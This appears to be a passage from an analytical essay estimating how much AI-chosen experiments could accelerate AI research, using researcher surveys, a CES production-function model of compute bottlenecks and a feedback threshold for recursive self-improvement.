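| Researcher | Overall progress | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times faster | 15% | 5% |
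| 2 | 3.3 times | Some, but less than from removing bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10 to 15% | 15 to 20% |

The last two columns give gains in the speed of a project's experiments, not of the whole project. Multiplying a researcher's figures together would probably count some savings twice. Researcher 3's lowest figures for removing bugs, designing better experiments and running smaller ones multiply to 40, twice that researcher's estimate for overall progress.

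No respondent expected more than a fivefold gain from better design. But each copy in the scenario is only as skilled as the person it replaces, so the estimates include the benefit of much more thinking time but not of better judgement. The sample was also only five people, whom Forethought found through its own contacts.

The researchers disagreed about how much experiment selection can improve. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well, that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments offer little guidance. Measurements of seed noise support the claim about noise. The claim about past experiments looks weaker now, given how much Claude Opus 5's predictions improved with records of earlier runs.

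Another researcher thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that the AI copies might pick more of those few. The copies could also read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

One researcher came close to the analogy with games, saying that AI systems have "more intuition than these dumb NAS search algorithms". NAS, or neural architecture search, is the automated design of networks, a problem to which AlphaX applied AlphaZero's method. The researcher expected the benefit to remain limited until AI systems could set priorities and plan research as well as people do.

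### Whether selection counts as labour or as compute

Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists use to describe how two inputs combine, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of AI software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is cognitive labour and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. $Y$, $K$ and $L$ all equal 1 today. $\rho$ sets how easily labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed $\alpha^{1/\rho}K$. With equal weights, $\rho = -0.2$ and today's compute, this limit is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a laboratory has.

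| $\rho$ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 fits every row, so it hardly narrows down $\rho$. Economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, with about −0.4 for American manufacturing. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research, partly because a limit below 10 seems implausible to him. He also notes that the economists' data usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude.

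Suppose that better selection improves research by a factor $q$. If we count this as extra labour, $L$ becomes $qL$. The labour term still shrinks to zero, and the limit stays at 32. If better selection instead makes each unit of compute $q$ times as valuable, $K$ becomes $qK$ and the limit becomes $32q$:

| Improvement in selection | Limit if it counts as labour | Limit if it multiplies the value of compute |
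|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 32 | 51 |
| 16 times | 32 | 512 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 32,000 |

The choice of assumption matters only when labour is abundant. With today's labour and $\rho = -0.2$, a thousandfold improvement in taste speeds up progress about 10 times under either assumption. If better taste multiplies the value of compute, the laboratory soon has too little labour to use that compute fully. The AI Futures Model gives a larger gain than either assumption because it multiplies all throughput by taste, so a thousandfold improvement in taste immediately makes research effort a thousand times larger.

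Experiment selection can reasonably be counted as a multiplier on compute. Compute matters to research because experiments need it, and Davidson points out that more efficient algorithms let laboratories run more experiments on the same compute. A laboratory that skips uninformative runs likewise learns more from the same chips. Davidson adds that economists' estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter.

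The eight researchers surveyed thought that replacing median researchers with top ones would speed up progress sixfold. With $\rho = -0.2$, a company would need about 100 times as many median researchers to get the same speedup. With manufacturing's $\rho$ of −0.4, no number would be enough, because adding median researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 5.7. So if the survey is right, either compute is less of a bottleneck than capital is in manufacturing, or top researchers contribute something that additional median researchers can't.

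Choosing experiments has always been part of researchers' work, so any estimate of $\rho$ from real research would already include the benefit of extra people thinking about what to run. Adding a separate multiplier would count that benefit twice. The 1.6-fold saving in chip time that Foster and colleagues measured looks like a multiplier on compute, but it came from extra reasoning about each choice, so it could also be labour replacing compute. Taste may also depend on compute, if researchers can only learn it from experiments.

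It is probably better to treat extra thinking about the same information as labour, and knowledge that lets a laboratory pick better experiments without extra thinking as a multiplier on the value of compute. The need to confirm results still caps that multiplier. If confirmation originally took a tenth of the compute, the multiplier is at most ten, so the limit on progress rises from 32 to 320 times rather than to 32,000.

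### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a value for $\rho$. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In their simplest calibrated model, this requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1.$$

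Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to this index. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

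Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI rose from roughly none to fourfold, or about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

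They leave research taste to future work, but their threshold can be used to compare possible savings from experiment selection. If selection alone had to meet the threshold, and each saving added fully to research effort, a 1.6-fold saving would be enough for about 3 points of progress on the index, a 16-fold saving for 18 points, and a thousandfold saving for about 45.

The same growth rates help determine whether better taste could accelerate progress by itself. If compute, staff and software efficiency all triple each year, the AI Futures Model's formulas imply a $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.65. To accelerate progress alone, taste would then have to improve at about three times Redwood Research's rate. Lifland's 38 per cent chance must therefore depend on cases in which taste improves much faster or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly.

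Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of research until the other parts limit further progress. Experiment selection could easily produce one, for example if a predictor worked on small experiments but not on large ones.

In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other forecasters also consider acceleration possible but unlikely. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction. The experts' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. The survey asked about a much smaller acceleration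 than the factors of 25 and 250 in AI 2027.

### Measured values and guesses

The forecasts combine well-measured quantities with others that nobody has measured:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of effective compute on capability | 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold increase | Regression across many models |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year | Several studies, with estimates from 1.5 to 10 times |
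| Effect of capability on research | About 9% per index point | Engineers' own reports |
| How well labour replaces compute | $\rho$ between −0.4 and 0 | Other industries and judgement; the data on AI firms are inconclusive |
| Spread of taste among researchers | 3.7 times from the median to the 99.9th percentile | Judgement and a survey with 12 responses |
| Taste beyond the human range | About 1.5 times per standard deviation | Extrapolation |

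The guesses matter most for experiment selection, and measurements of AI systems' current taste don't agree either. Anthropic found that its best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time on TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. But Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI systems may be better at choosing the next step in a project than at judging which project is worth starting, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

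A laboratory could measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Researchers could measure how quickly taste improves by repeating a trial like Foster and colleagues' with several generations of models as the judge, while keeping the same agent to write and run the experiments. Forecasters could then use the change in saving between generations as a measured rate of improvement instead of relying on exam scores.
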